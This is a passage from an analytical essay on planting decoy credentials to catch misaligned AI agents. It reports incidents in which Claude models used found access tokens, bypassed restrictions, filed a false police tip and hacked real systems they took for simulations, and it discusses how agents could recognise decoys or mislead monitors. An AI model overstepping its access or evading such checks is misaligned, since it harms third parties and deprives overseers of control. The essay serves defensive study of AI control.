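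With the same figures, if an agent leaves one decoy untouched, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But if half of misaligned agents are too cautious to touch any decoy, the probability falls only to about 0.54%, and it can't fall below 0.5% however many more decoys the agent leaves untouched.

Real cases often don't fit clearly into the two categories used so far, misaligned and benign. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

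Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises two cases in which Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found. In one, it took working tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In the other, during a researcher's statistics project, it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. If any of these tokens had been a canary, using it would have raised an alarm.

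Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The models seem to have been trying only to finish their work. Touching a decoy for this reason is therefore poor evidence of a hidden aim, but it isn't really a false alarm, because a company would still want to know that its agent uses any key it finds.

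Anthropic's report doesn't provide a real figure to replace the invented 2% either. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, and that the review was still under way.

When an agent touches a decoy, the company's first response should be one it can undo, because permanently shutting down every such agent would remove about two benign agents for each misaligned one. The company can suspend the agent, change the real passwords and have someone read the agent's records to find out why it touched the decoy.

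### Agents that recognise tests

A decoy is a small test of the agent, so research on whether models can recognise tests gives some idea of how many decoys they might recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment "evaluation awareness". It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, scored by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, while nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

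If an agent could tell a single decoy from the real store that well, 19 decoys would give very little protection. In the bell-curve model of graded evidence, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of about 2.3. An agent that opened the most genuine-looking store first would then reach the real one about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5% if it chose at random. With a score of 0.83, it would succeed about a third of the time.

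These are probably overestimates, because a whole transcript contains many more clues than one key in a folder. The researchers also asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, which an agent busy with its work may not stop to consider.

*EvalDetectBench* concerns whole tests, but *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) separates the signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice format or a famous question that the model remembers from training. As its title suggests, larger models seem to rely less on format and more on context. A fake key with the right number of characters may therefore fool a small model, while a larger one may notice that the key is out of place in its folder. One remedy is to turn things the company no longer needs into decoys. For example, an old credential store whose passwords have been changed has a real history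 and is already in a plausible location.

The company can't measure how often the agent recognizes a trap by counting how often it mentions one. *EvalDetectBench* calls the rate of such remarks a lower bound, because models that answer without writing out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

A company might estimate r by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in every model it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. However, a classifier can also pick up differences between prompts that don't affect what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats recognising a test and behaving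 differently because of it as separate questions.

Some safety tests have already proved hard to interpret because the model recognised that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. According to the model's system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model showed clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. A company that uses only a few decoy designs could easily have the same trouble interpreting its results.

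### Agents that treat real systems as tests

Claude Haiku 4.5 has also treated a real website as part of an exercise. In an automated test in July 2026, it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

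According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, while reviewing old transcripts, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

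Decoys would not have helped, because Anthropic can't plant them on other people's websites. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. Restricting access this way also makes decoys more useful, because they can then cover a larger share of what the agent can reach.

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 contains clearer evidence that models can mistake real systems for simulated ones. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

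The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions. When one approach failed, it tried others for hours. An agent without an easy route may therefore search widely enough to encounter many decoys. The model also kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

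Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on what it did. The model abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

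Decoys could encourage this kind of reasoning. If a company has 19 decoys for one real password store, 95% of its apparent stores are fake. An agent that would never open a store it believed to be real might open one of these because it is probably a decoy, and 5% of the time it would get the company's passwords.

The limits on the agent therefore shouldn't depend on which stores are real. The company can tell the agent that every store outside its task is off limits, real or fake, and treat touching one as a breach whatever the agent believed. Reminders can help if they are recent. Claude Mythos 5 never stopped in replays without a reminder of which systems belonged to its task. When Anthropic added one, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

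A company could put such a notice on the real store and on all the decoys. If the notice turned away 90% of the benign agents and none of the misaligned ones, the rate at which benign agents touch a decoy in the earlier example would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and 83% of touches would come from misaligned agents. The 90% figure comes from a single incident in which one model was sent a message rather than shown a notice on a machine, so a company would have to test its own notice.

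In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would have done on a real system. Similarly, an agent may touch a decoy only because it recognises it as fake, so the touch may not show what the agent would do with a real target.

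An alarm decoy has an advantage over monitoring that relies on an agent's explanations, because its alarm goes off however the agent explains its actions. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it gave weight to the model's own account of its actions.

### Whether routine decoys damage trust

Some people object to routinely deceiving AI systems. If an organisation regularly plants decoys for its agents, the agents have less reason to believe what it tells them. That could be dangerous, because operators sometimes need an agent to believe them. Claude Mythos 5 gave up its plan when it read a plain statement that the machine was real. The same statement might have no effect on an agent that had already encountered hundreds of convincing fakes.

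An agent that is often misled by a company also has little reason to rely on the company's promises, such as a promise not to punish it for reporting its own mistakes. Using decoys is also in tension with what some developers want to tell their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the company's vision for the model and is written primarily for Claude, describes transparency about the company's intentions as important. If AI systems turn out to have interests, deceiving them may be wrong even when it does no practical harm.

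One reply is that the company can tell its agents that some of the keys and stores in the network are decoys, without telling them which. Random placement works even against a searcher who knows the method, so the 1/(k + 1) rule still holds. Many companies treat their staff this way when they announce that they will occasionally send fake phishing emails.

Disclosure may even strengthen the defence, because a penalty can deter only an agent that knows about it, and a warning held back the agents in Tracebit's experiment. But an agent that expects decoys may look for them more carefully, and the attackers that Cordeiro and colleagues tested were very good at spotting decoys once they knew the signs. The company should therefore disclose that it uses decoys but keep their features secret.

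The kind of deception also matters. A canary key in a folder unrelated to the agent's work misleads only an agent that goes there and tries the key, while a false instruction or an invented emergency misleads every agent that receives it, including those that do exactly as they are told. Decoys like the canary key also cause fewer false alarms, so in this respect the company gives up little by not deceiving well-behaved agents.

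The company could go further and keep one channel free of deception. For example, it might promise never to use a certain kind of signed message to make a false statement about whether a system is real. An operator could then use such a message to stop an agent that believes it is in a simulation. But keeping the promise would prevent the company from ever testing how its agents respond to a false message of this kind. The company would also have to protect the channel carefully, since a single forged message could destroy agents' trust in it.

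These replies don't fully answer the objection. A disclosed decoy is still meant to be mistaken for something real, and an agent that knows about decoys may still be more inclined to treat real systems as fake. The strength of this effect is an open question, which a company could study by comparing agents that work with and without decoys. If the agents with decoys became more careless with real systems, or began to ignore honest warnings, the company would have to weigh that harm against the decoys' benefits. For an agent that has no way to reach the store, the decoys would have no benefit to offset the harm.
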